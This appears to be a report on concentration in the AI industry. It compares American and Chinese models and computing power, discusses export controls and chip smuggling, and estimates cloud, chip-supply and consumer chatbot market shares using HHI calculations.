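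The points are comparable over time. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2026), GPT-4 scored above 1,300 and the best Chinese model scored below 1,000. Under the chess rating formula, voters would choose GPT-4 at least 85 percent of the time with a gap that large. In February 2025, DeepSeek's R1 was five points behind OpenAI's o1, which is practically a tie. With a 39-point gap, voters choose the American model about 56 percent of the time.

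Tests of harder tasks show a wider gap than Arena does. The best Chinese models were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's index and, in September 2026, nine points behind on the Artificial Analysis index. The difference between the tests may arise because many people on Arena ask questions that any good model can answer. Chinese models were much closer than in 2023, but the gap had closed only in the kind of quality that Arena's voters notice.

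China seems to have done this with far less private money. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. That ratio overstates the difference in total AI investment because the Chinese state also invests through government guidance funds. These funds invested an estimated $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, though the AI portion can't be determined from that total.

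### Where the computing power is

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, found by searching company announcements, supercomputer rankings and records of model training. It counts systems that had AI chips on a single campus and, when they opened, at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer.

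The United States had about 70 percent of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' data at the start of 2019 and about 75 percent in March 2025. China's share rose from about 20 percent to about 40 percent in early 2022, then fell to about 15 percent. The researchers doubt whether the peak was real, because they estimate that their data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and one large system can move a country's share. The data include about half of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's. The researchers trust the recent national shares more because these agreed with other data. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data on clusters, still treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because little public information exists about Chinese sites.

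Even within this dataset, the size of the American lead depends on the unit. The shares measure 16-bit arithmetic, in which the American total is about five times the Chinese one. Pilz and colleagues also convert each system into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it, using the least precise number format its chips support. By this measure, the United States had 850,000 and China 110,000, a ratio of nearly eight to one. AI developers increasingly use the less precise formats, so the second ratio may describe current work better.

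Ownership of computing power changed more than its location. Companies owned less than 40 percent of computing performance in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent. El Capitan, the largest known public system, had 22 percent of the performance of xAI's Colossus. The actual shift may have been larger, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. A public laboratory can still rent time on a private system, but it depends on the owner's prices and terms.

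Counts of data centres give a very different ranking. They count a small building full of office servers the same as a campus with 200,000 AI chips. Stanford HAI reports 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China. Germany has more data centres than China, although the European Union had less than half of China's AI computing power in the Pilz data.

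Newer estimates are based on chips instead of buildings. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 analysis of customs records, which found that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. A separate Epoch AI estimate of who owns the chips found that Chinese companies had just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling.

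| Estimate | What it measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, start of 2019 | Location of large AI supercomputers | about 70% | about 20% |
| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | Location of large AI supercomputers | about 75% | about 15% |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Ownership of AI chips | at least 71% | just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Where chips sold since 2022 ended up | 72% | about 10% |

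The 71 percent is a minimum because it includes only Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Estimates of the United States' share agree closely, but estimates of China's share differ by a factor of three. This is partly because some estimates count chips by who owns them and others by where they are hosted, and partly because Chinese hardware is hard to count.

None of these figures shows where the users are. An American company can serve customers in Brazil from Virginia, and a Chinese developer can rent computers abroad. The sellers' nationality gives a partial view of this trade. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, took 61 percent of the $167.7 billion worldwide cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). AI-specific services made up about a third of that market.

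### Sovereign AI: announced and built

Many governments want to control their own AI computing power, and sometimes their own models, which officials and chip sellers call "sovereign AI". In 2024 India's government approved a programme to buy access to more than 10,000 AI chips for the country's researchers and start-ups. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. That May, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt data centre site in Abu Dhabi.

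Some rankings appear to count such plans as finished. Voronoi, a website for data graphics, credits the United States with 39.6 million H100-equivalents, the United Arab Emirates with 23 million and Saudi Arabia with more than seven million. The American and Emirati figures are each higher than the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI gives for the entire world at the end of 2025. Voronoi also lists only 188,000 chips for the Emirates, so each would have to match about 120 H100s, and no such chip exists. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* has almost the same American total and cites Epoch AI's list of clusters as its main source. That list includes both planned and working sites, and the most likely explanation for the high totals is that the rankings add the two together.

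Countries had built much less by March 2025. Pilz and colleagues found 50,000 H100-equivalents in the European Union, or 250,000 to 500,000 if they missed the same share there as elsewhere. The EU had a little under 5 percent of the computing performance in their data. All countries outside the United States, China and the EU, including Britain, Japan, India and the Gulf states, together had roughly another 5 percent. Germany has since opened JUPITER, a public supercomputer with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. It is among Europe's largest but has about an eighth as many chips as Colossus had in March 2025.

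The customs estimate leaves about 18 percent of AI compute outside the United States and China. This could mean that the rest of the world has been catching up, but the estimate also covers smaller installations, which Pilz and colleagues excluded. Customs records are useful for judging sovereign projects because they cover only chips that already exist.

Countries with little AI compute are hard to describe because their systems fall below the datasets' size thresholds. In March 2025, a new system needed the equivalent of about 2,000 of the chips in Colossus to enter the Pilz data, so a country with several clusters of 500 would appear to have none. Stanford HAI's map of ordinary data centres has no data for many African countries, though they may have data centres. People in countries with little compute can still use AI through foreign clouds, but their governments have little to fall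 back on if a supplier or its government withdraws access.

### What export controls changed

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, and the US government restricted those too a year later. Since then it has both tightened and relaxed the rules for particular chips.

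China's share of computing power fell after the first controls, but it is unclear how much the controls contributed. The apparent peak in China's share in 2022 may not be real. American companies also began buying chips on an enormous scale after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, which would have reduced China's share even without the controls.

The effect on China's own production is easier to see. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China also remains more dependent on foreign chips than the United States, and Epoch AI's model estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed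 to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

Smuggling has partly offset the export controls. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of China's total. It uses evidence of chips leaving legal channels and evidence from the market inside China, which consists of journalists' interviews, sale contracts and photographs of chips. The same chips can appear in both sets of evidence, so adding them would count some chips twice.

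China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. Smuggled chips could explain the difference, although two countries can also record the same legal shipment differently.

The uncertainty about smuggling is large enough to change China's position. If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of China's total, China had about two million at the end of 2025, or 12 percent of Stanford HAI's world figure. With the same number of legal chips, the low estimate of smuggling would put China near 10 percent and the high one near 17 percent, which is still far below the American share.

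A country with so much less hardware can still produce models only months behind the best, partly because training a single model takes a small portion of a leading site's computing power. Pilz and colleagues found that, from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. This comparison leaves out the experiments before the final training run and the chips needed to serve millions of customers afterwards. A shortage of compute probably hampers Chinese developers more in those two areas than in the training run itself.

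## Who controls the chips, cloud and data centres?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 61 percent of the cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, the same share as three years earlier. The hardware behind the cloud comes from fewer suppliers. One company designs most AI accelerators, three make the fast memory that accelerators need, and one does most of the packaging that joins the two.

### Cloud market shares since 2020

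Synergy Research Group estimates each quarter how much businesses spend on rented computers, rented software platforms and private clouds that a provider hosts for one customer. In the third quarter of 2020, Amazon had about 33 percent of this market, Microsoft had just over 18 percent, and Google, Alibaba and Tencent together had 17 percent (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Growth Rate Nudges Up as Amazon and Microsoft Solidify Leadership*, 2020). The three largest providers had been gaining share since well before the AI boom. The share of all other companies fell from 48 percent in early 2018 to 36 percent in early 2022 (Synergy Research Group, *Huge Cloud Market Still Growing at 34% Per Year*, 2022).

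The table gives the shares as Synergy first published them. The company shares for 2021 and 2022 come from ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the cloud market* and MediaPost's *Amazon, Microsoft, Google Account For 65% Of Cloud Services*. The last column is the sum of the squares of the three shares, which makes up most of the HHI.

| Quarter | Market ($bn) | Amazon (%) | Microsoft (%) | Google (%) | Top three (%) | Sum of the three squares |
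|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2020 | 32.8 | 33 | 18 | – | – | – |
| Q3 2021 | 45 | 33 | 20 | 10 | 63 | 1,589 |
| Q1 2022 | 52.7 | 33 | 22 | 10 | 65 | 1,673 |
| Q3 2023 | 68.1 | 32 | 23 | 11 | 66 | 1,674 |
| Q3 2024 | 83.8 | 31 | 20 | 13 | 64 | 1,530 |
| Q3 2025 | 106.9 | 29 | 20 | 13 | 63 | 1,410 |
| Q2 2026 | 143.4 | 28 | 20 | 15 | 63 | 1,409 |
| Q3 2026 | 167.7 | 26 | 19 | 16 | 61 | 1,293 |

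The top three cloud providers' combined share seems to fall from 66 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, but this is because Synergy Research Group changed its definitions. According to a footnote in Synergy's *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* (2024), the firm had moved some of Microsoft's Azure revenue into a separate category for software that customers use as a finished service. The 66 percent, from Synergy's *AI Helps to Stabilize Quarterly Cloud Market Growth Rate* (2023), predates that change. Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) later put the share at 61, 62 and 63 percent in the third quarters of 2023, 2024 and 2025. It fell back to 61 percent in 2026.

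Their revenue still grew 52 percent in that third year, from about $67 billion a quarter to $102 billion, while everyone else's grew by about 65 percent.

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) lists enough companies to calculate the HHI for cloud beyond the top three, where analysts often stop. Alibaba and Oracle had 4 percent each, SpaceX had 3, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce had 2 each. Twelve more had about 1 percent each. The squares of these shares add 65 points to the 1,293 from the top three, for an index of about 1,358, the same as for a market of 7.4 equal firms. The remaining 10 percent of the market belongs to companies too small to add more than about five points. Rounding matters more, because half a percentage point on Amazon's share moves the index by 26.

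The same calculation for 2020 gives at least 1,540, but it uses Synergy's older definition of Microsoft's revenue. The index has probably fallen since then, and it has stayed below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. Much of the recent fall comes from Google catching up with Amazon.

Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) gives the top three providers 28, 20 and 15 percent of the cloud market, 63 percent in total. Their 67 percent share in the same report is for public cloud only, which excludes the private clouds that providers host for single customers.

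Research firms also define the market differently. Computer Weekly's *Global cloud infrastructure spending hits $102.6bn in Q3 2025* reports that Omdia put the top three companies' combined share at 66 percent that quarter, compared with Synergy's 63 percent. ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026) reports that Gartner put Amazon's share alone at about 37 percent. That figure is probably higher because Gartner counted a narrower set of services. The squares of Omdia's three shares (32, 22 and 11 percent) add up to 1,629, which is 219 more than the total from Synergy's shares.

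### Neoclouds and AI labs as cloud providers

Neoclouds, the newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, have grown quickly. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reports that the largest, CoreWeave, increased its quarterly revenue from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in two years and joined the top ten cloud providers. By mid-2026, nine neoclouds were among the top 40.

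Neoclouds had 5 percent of the whole cloud market in early 2026 and a much larger share of its AI segments, according to Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026). If nearly all their revenue came from AI, and AI made up about a third of the market, they had roughly 15 percent of AI cloud services. The HHI for the whole cloud market may therefore poorly reflect the choices available to a customer who needs only accelerators.

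Neoclouds pay for much of their equipment with debt secured against the chips and their customers' contracts. In 2024, CoreWeave arranged a $7.5 billion loan led by the investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar. Nvidia, which supplies CoreWeave's chips, is also a shareholder. Microsoft, a competitor, was CoreWeave's largest customer and accounted for 62 percent of its 2024 revenue, according to CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus. In March 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy up to $11.9 billion of computing from CoreWeave and received $350 million of its stock as part of the deal.

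A neocloud therefore adds another owner of data centres, but not necessarily an independent one. If Microsoft had stopped renting, CoreWeave would have had to find other customers for most of its business while still repaying its lenders. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told CRN that many of the newcomers would struggle to make a profit and that he expected consolidation.

Two AI labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, now appear in the cloud rankings because Synergy's market includes software platforms that customers pay for by use. When a bank pays Anthropic to use Claude in the bank's own software, the payment counts as cloud revenue. But Anthropic runs Claude largely on computers rented from companies such as Amazon and Google, and those rental payments count as cloud revenue too. If the bank pays $100 and Anthropic spends $60 of it on rented computing, the two payments add $160 to cloud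 revenue, so $60 is counted twice. Synergy does not mention correcting for this in its releases.

This could account for most of the top three's recent loss of share. Anthropic had about 2 percent of the market in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI about 1 percent. Excluding them, the top three would have 61 of the remaining 97 percentage points, or 63 percent, the same share as a year earlier. The comparison is not exact, because OpenAI was already selling cloud services in 2025. A lab's sales through its own platform can lower Amazon's market share even when the lab runs on machines Amazon owns.

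SpaceX's 3 percent is better evidence of a new competitor, because SpaceX owns large data centres. It merged with xAI in February 2026 and began selling cloud services the same year. TelecomTV reports that it was in the top ten by the third quarter.

### Partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs

The three largest cloud companies are also investors in the two leading labs. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. In a typical deal, the cloud company supplies money and computing power, the lab promises to spend on that company's cloud, and the cloud company can sell the lab's models to its customers.

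*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, including deals between AI developers and cloud companies. Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, beginning with $1.25 billion. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and in October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The documents link Microsoft and OpenAI in all 48 months from November 2022 to October 2026, and Anthropic and Google in 44 of them.

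In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic to hand over information for a study of their three partnerships. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The investors had received significant equity, rights to a share of revenue and, to varying degrees, exclusivity, consultation rights and some control. The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on their investors' cloud services.

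FTC staff identified three ways such terms could harm competition. Other developers might find it harder to get computing power and engineers. A lab that had built its systems around one cloud might find it expensive to leave. A cloud company could also learn technical and commercial details about a lab that competitors would not have. The staff did not conclude that any partnership was illegal, and they did not measure any harm.

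Some of the terms have loosened since then. OpenAI now also offers its models through Google Cloud, and an April 2026 article in Cen and colleagues' dataset describes OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft as no longer exclusive, though Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology until 2032. Anthropic has two cloud companies as investors, so it can shift some work between suppliers more easily than a lab with only one, but both companies also sell their own AI models.

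Requiring a lab to spend an investment on the investor's cloud also makes cloud revenue harder to interpret. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends $6 billion of it on that company's cloud, the company's revenue and market share both rise. The lab does use the computing, but it buys it with the investor's money. Cen and colleagues also found longer loops of investment and spending. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati company that helped found the investment firm MGX. MGX then invested in OpenAI, which buys cloud services from Microsoft.

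### Who owns the chips and who designs them

Meta sells too little cloud computing to appear in Synergy's top 20, but it is one of the largest owners of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned at least 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The squares of their shares would add up to about 1,000 if the five shares were equal, and about 1,150 if one company had 25 percent and the other four split the rest of the 71 percent equally. Chip ownership would have to be much more unequal than that for its concentration index to exceed the one for cloud revenue.

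Accelerator design is far more concentrated. Akimitsu cites analysts' estimates that one firm, evidently Nvidia, supplies about 86 percent of accelerators, but does not calculate a concentration index. That share alone contributes 7,396 points, and the rest of the market can add at most 196, so the index is about 7,400 to 7,600. Sales-based estimates can miss the accelerators that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, so Nvidia's share of all AI computing power is probably lower.

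Google and Amazon are also the most important challengers to Nvidia. Google has designed its own accelerators, called TPUs, for about a decade, and in October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of them. According to TelecomTV, Google now sells TPU systems to other data-centre operators, and these sales contributed meaningfully to its cloud division's 103 percent growth in the third quarter of 2026. These sales are also one reason the division's revenue of $30.7 billion exceeds Google's roughly $27 billion share of the market Synergy measures.

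Amazon's chip business had an annual run rate of more than $10 billion in early 2026, according to TechTarget's *GenAI drives $119B cloud revenue in Q4*. That total combines Trainium, its AI accelerator, with Graviton, a general-purpose processor, so AI chips account for only part of it. Amazon's chips give customers an alternative to Nvidia, but customers still depend on TSMC, which makes Nvidia's accelerators and the most important ones from Google and Amazon.

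The companies that own most of the chips also plan to buy the most. The world's largest cloud operators spent just over $37 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2020 and $99 billion in the first nine months, according to *Synergy Research* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2020). Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook spent more than all the others combined. The same four planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. That is about five and a half times the annual pace of all the large operators in 2020.

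Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's total also covers warehouses, and companies can change their plans. Still, a newcomer would need a very large amount of capital to match even one of the four. Some of the money goes to competitors, because Google sells chips and computing to companies that own data centres. For example, Cen and colleagues' dataset includes a $10 billion cloud contract between Google and Meta.

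### Comparing the layers

Akimitsu's main contribution is to put these layers on a single scale. The table gives the effective number of firms in each layer that Akimitsu measures by firm.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Effective number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest developer) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
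| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet scanners | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

The index rises at every step from models back to the machines that make chips. Akimitsu argues that regulators and commentators focus on the wrong end of this chain by mostly discussing models and cloud. Competition authorities can do little about suppliers at the other end, because most are abroad and none gained their position through a merger. Governments that want more suppliers have to use subsidies, trade policy and guaranteed purchases instead.

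The general pattern is convincing, but the individual numbers are much less exact than they look. The 1,410 for cloud is the sum of three squared shares for the third quarter of 2025 (841, 400 and 169), because Akimitsu leaves out firms that a source does not name. The same method gives 1,293 a year later. The 8,100 for packaging is the square of TSMC's 90 percent share. Memory has three suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. If the leader has 57 percent and the index is 4,174, the only whole-number shares the other two can have are 22 and 21 percent. If the leader had 60 percent and the others 20 each, the index would be 4,400.

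The data in Akimitsu's paper also vary in quality from row to row. The figures for chips come mostly from market researchers, whose methods outsiders cannot fully check. The figures for the two least concentrated layers are based on proxies, namely cloud revenue and traffic on OpenRouter. A better measure of model use could considerably raise or lower the figure in the first row, which would change the contrast between the first and last rows.

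A narrow market definition can also raise an index. Akimitsu's packaging figure is TSMC's share of CoWoS packaging, and CoWoS is TSMC's name for its own process. TSMC's share would be lower if the market included similar packaging from Intel and Samsung. Akimitsu's point that chipmakers have no ready substitute is probably right for chips already in production but less so for designs several years away.

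The layers without an index may not all fit the pattern. Five firms make 70 percent of the equipment for chip factories, but if they were equal in size, they would contribute only 980 points to the index, less than the top three firms contribute in cloud. Akimitsu measures minerals by country instead of by firm, so the 9,804 for gallium doesn't show how many Chinese firms compete to sell the metal.

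### Counting relationships instead of revenue

Cen and colleagues instead measure concentration by treating the industry as a network in which companies are points and business relationships are links. A company's share is its fraction of all the links. To build the network, they searched Google month by month for news about 36 model developers and used a language model to record who supplied, invested in or worked with whom. They checked 50 of the relationships by hand and fully confirmed 45. They could no longer check the sources for four of the others, and one was recorded with the wrong status.

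On the usual scale, the index for the whole network of companies is about 200, equivalent to 51 companies with equal shares. It is 540 for chips and computing, 360 for models and 260 for data. Akimitsu also finds hardware more concentrated than models, but at far higher levels. The index here counts a supply contract worth billions the same as a small software integration, so it barely reflects Nvidia's dominance of sales. Cen and colleagues say that weighting companies by revenue would probably give higher concentration.

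They also conclude that concentration rose between December 2022 and June 2026, but their measures give conflicting results. The Gini coefficient and the share of links held by the top tenth of companies both fell during 2023 and then rose. But the effective number of companies also rose, which means less concentration.

For example, suppose ten companies have ten links each. The top tenth is one company with 10 percent of the links, the Gini is zero and the HHI is 1,000. Then 90 newcomers arrive with one link each. The top tenth is now the original ten companies, which have 53 percent of the links, and the Gini rises. But the HHI falls to about 300 because no company now has more than about 5 percent of the links.

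The number of companies in the actual network grew steadily over the period, so the same effect could explain the opposite movements. Part of the rise in inequality may also come from the search, which started from large developers and depended on what journalists chose to report. The results are stronger evidence that newcomers keep connecting to the same few companies than that those companies have gained market power. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most links, and four of the five now also sell cloud services.

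## Is the consumer chatbot market still dominated by ChatGPT?

ChatGPT is still the largest consumer chatbot, but 2026 estimates of its share run from 46 to 81 percent. Some count website visits, some also count phone app opens, and others count users. ChatGPT has lost share on all of these measures, mostly to Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, although its share of website visits stopped falling in spring 2026.

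### Users and visits since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had more than 100 million users by January 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Become Fastest App To Reach 1 Billion Monthly Active Users* (2026). Google and Anthropic opened chatbot websites in March 2023, and xAI's Grok followed in November. ChatGPT kept growing, and OpenAI counted more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, 900 million in February 2026 and 1.2 billion in September. The market researcher Sensor Tower (2026) estimated that the mobile app alone passed one billion monthly users in May 2026. Monthly counts are higher than weekly ones because they include less frequent users, so the two can't be compared directly.

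The Gemini app also grew. Google reported 750 million monthly users in February 2026 and 950 million in July, and the count passed one billion in August.

Shares are harder to trace, but the web-traffic company Similarweb estimates visits to each chatbot's website. Infobae reports that, by Similarweb's estimates, ChatGPT had 71.8 percent of visits in October 2025 and 56.4 percent in September 2026, when Gemini had 25.0 percent and Claude had 9.6 percent. ChatGPT's share was lower in April, at 53.7 percent, according to Xataka.

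The table uses a longer series from the same Similarweb data, which a marketing agency compiled for Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). ChatGPT's shares in this series are about a point higher, probably because it covers only seven assistants and counts fewer visits to Microsoft's Copilot. The last column is the HHI calculated from all seven shares.

| Month | ChatGPT (%) | Gemini (%) | Claude (%) | Other four (%) | HHI |
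|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 76.5 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 16.6 | 6,040 |
| May 2025 | 79.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 12.0 | 6,350 |
| October 2025 | 73.1 | 14.0 | 2.3 | 10.5 | 5,580 |
| January 2026 | 64.5 | 23.3 | 2.3 | 9.9 | 4,740 |
| April 2026 | 54.7 | 27.4 | 8.2 | 9.7 | 3,840 |
| July 2026 | 55.3 | 27.3 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 3,920 |
| October 2026 | 56.6 | 24.7 | 11.7 | 6.9 | 3,970 |

ChatGPT lost share even though its visits barely fell. Its website had 6.17 billion visits in October 2025 and 6.05 billion a year later. Over the same year, visits to the other six services doubled from about 2.3 billion to 4.6 billion, and nearly all of the increase went to Gemini and Claude. The smaller services are shrinking as a group, and Perplexity lost 60 percent of its visits. The market went from one large service to one large and two medium ones, and the rest get few visits.

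### What each estimate counts

| Company | What it counts | Period | ChatGPT's share | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarweb | Visits in a web browser | September 2026 | 56.4% | Apps, AI inside other products |
| Graphite | Browser visits plus mobile app sessions | July to September 2026 | 81.4% | Desktop apps, Copilot, Meta AI |
| Sensor Tower | People who used a service that month, on the web or an app | End of May 2026 | 46% | How often each person used it |
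| Comscore | Prompts from people on its panel | June 2026 | 50% | People who did not join the panel |

*Similarweb* calculates visits from a panel of users, data from partners and internet providers, web crawlers, and websites that share their own records. A visit lasts until the person has been inactive for 30 minutes, so a ten-second question and an afternoon's work can each count as one visit. The list covers general-purpose assistants with their own web address. It excludes Meta AI, which people mostly use inside Meta's apps, and Chinese assistants such as ByteDance's Doubao. It also excludes paid business use through programming interfaces.

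Graphite, a marketing agency, adds Similarweb's estimates of mobile app sessions to the same Similarweb visits, so the two figures come from one data supplier and differ mainly in whether they include apps. For July to September 2026, *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports Graphite's shares for the six services it covers as 81.4 percent for ChatGPT, 6.8 for Claude, 5 for Gemini, 4 for DeepSeek, 1.9 for Grok and 0.9 for Perplexity.

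Apps account for a much larger share of ChatGPT's sessions than of Gemini's. ChatGPT had 61.35 billion of the 76 billion sessions in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Only about 5.9 billion of ChatGPT's sessions were website visits, so apps supplied roughly 90 percent. Gemini's 5 percent share is about 3.8 billion sessions, of which 2.6 billion were website visits, so its app supplied less than a third.

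That Gemini figure looks too low. Spread over 950 million monthly users, 3.8 billion sessions would be only four per person a month, compared with about 51 for each of ChatGPT's weekly users. Momentic points out that much of Gemini's use runs through Android, Google's search app and its office software. The session count may miss a good deal of that use. Graphite has had a similar problem with Google's search app. In March 2026 it estimated that people worldwide used AI assistants 56 percent as much as search engines, but in November it dropped the comparison because it could not tell how much use of Google's Android app was search, according to Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*.

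The unit also favours apps. Opening an app five times in twenty minutes may add five sessions, while returning to a website five times in the same period adds one visit. Graphite's March report, *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, checked Similarweb's search-traffic data against the records of eight websites and found a median correlation of 0.86. It could not check the app data, which now make up most of the total. The report discloses that Graphite, which sells services for appearing in search and AI answers, has a financial interest in showing that AI use is large.

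Sensor Tower's True Audience measure counts unique users across mobile apps and the web. ChatGPT's share on this measure fell below 50 percent for the first time in March 2026. By the end of May it was 46 percent (1.1 billion users), compared with 27.7 percent for Gemini (662 million) and 10.3 percent for Claude (245 million), according to The American Bazaar.

ChatGPT's 1.1 billion users are 46 percent of a total of about 2.4 billion, which adds up every service's users and so counts somebody who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini twice. ChatGPT must therefore reach more than 46 percent of chatbot users. The count also ignores how much time people spend with each service. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) gives Sensor Tower's estimates of about 215 minutes a month for each ChatGPT user, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. If these averages hold for the user counts above, ChatGPT has 55 percent of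 the three services' users but 71 percent of the time spent on them. Much of the difference between Sensor Tower's figure and Graphite's therefore comes from how heavily people use each service.

Sensor Tower's own figures can also seem to conflict. It put ChatGPT's share of monthly users at 46 percent in May 2026 and over 60 percent in the third quarter, but a real rise of that size is unlikely. If the other services had kept their combined 1.3 billion users from May, ChatGPT would have needed about 1.9 billion to reach 60 percent. The later figure more likely counts only mobile apps, or fewer services. Leaving out websites greatly lowers the count for Claude, which had 56 million monthly users on its app in the second quarter and 245 million on the app and web together. It hardly changes the count for ChatGPT, whose app alone has about a billion users. Counting only the three largest services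 would by itself raise ChatGPT's May share to 55 percent.

ChatGPT's share of prompts among members of Comscore's panel fell from 70 to 50 percent between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17 to 30 percent and Claude's from 2 to 11, according to Digiday's *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (2026). Prompts are a closer measure of the amount of use than visits or users are. The panel has between 500,000 and a million members, but people who agree to let a company record what they do online may not be typical chatbot users.

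Most of these counts miss AI that people use inside search engines and office software. *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 44 percent of American adults said they had ever used ChatGPT, 24 percent Gemini, 17 percent Copilot and 14 percent Meta AI. Copilot had more than a third as many American users as ChatGPT, although it has only 1.5 percent of chatbot website visits worldwide. The survey doesn't measure frequency, so many of those people may have tried Copilot only once, in a Word document.

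### How concentrated the market is

The HHI calculated from the seven shares that Infobae gives for September 2026 is about 3,900, equivalent to 2.6 equal-sized firms. Graphite's six shares give an HHI of about 6,700, equivalent to 1.5 firms, and Sensor Tower's shares for May give about 3,000. The market is highly concentrated by all three measures, since each is far above the 1,800 threshold.

The trend depends more on the measure. Measured by website visits, the index fell by about 2,500 points between May 2025 and April 2026 and then rose slightly. It fell less when measured by sessions. ChatGPT's sessions grew 24 percent in the year to September 2026 while total sessions grew 37 percent, so its share a year earlier was about 89 percent, which alone would put the index near 8,000. ChatGPT's website visits were flat while its sessions grew, so part of its lost share on the web may reflect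 people moving to the app. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* makes a similar point about web counts in general.

### What moved the shares

Google can show Gemini to people who never looked for a chatbot, because it owns the most used search engine, Android and widely used office software. Huang attributes Gemini's growth in Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea to this distribution. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* finds that Gemini took most of the share that ChatGPT lost in the year to May 2026, although Claude grew faster from a smaller base.

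Distribution does not guarantee use, though. Microsoft includes Copilot in Windows and Office, yet The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* reports that the number of Americans using the 365 Copilot app each month fell 31 percent in a year. Gemini had 44.8 percent of visits in Italy in September 2026, ahead of ChatGPT's 43.5 percent, but only 14.3 percent in Britain. Its worldwide share has fallen since June, even though Google could still promote it through Android and search.

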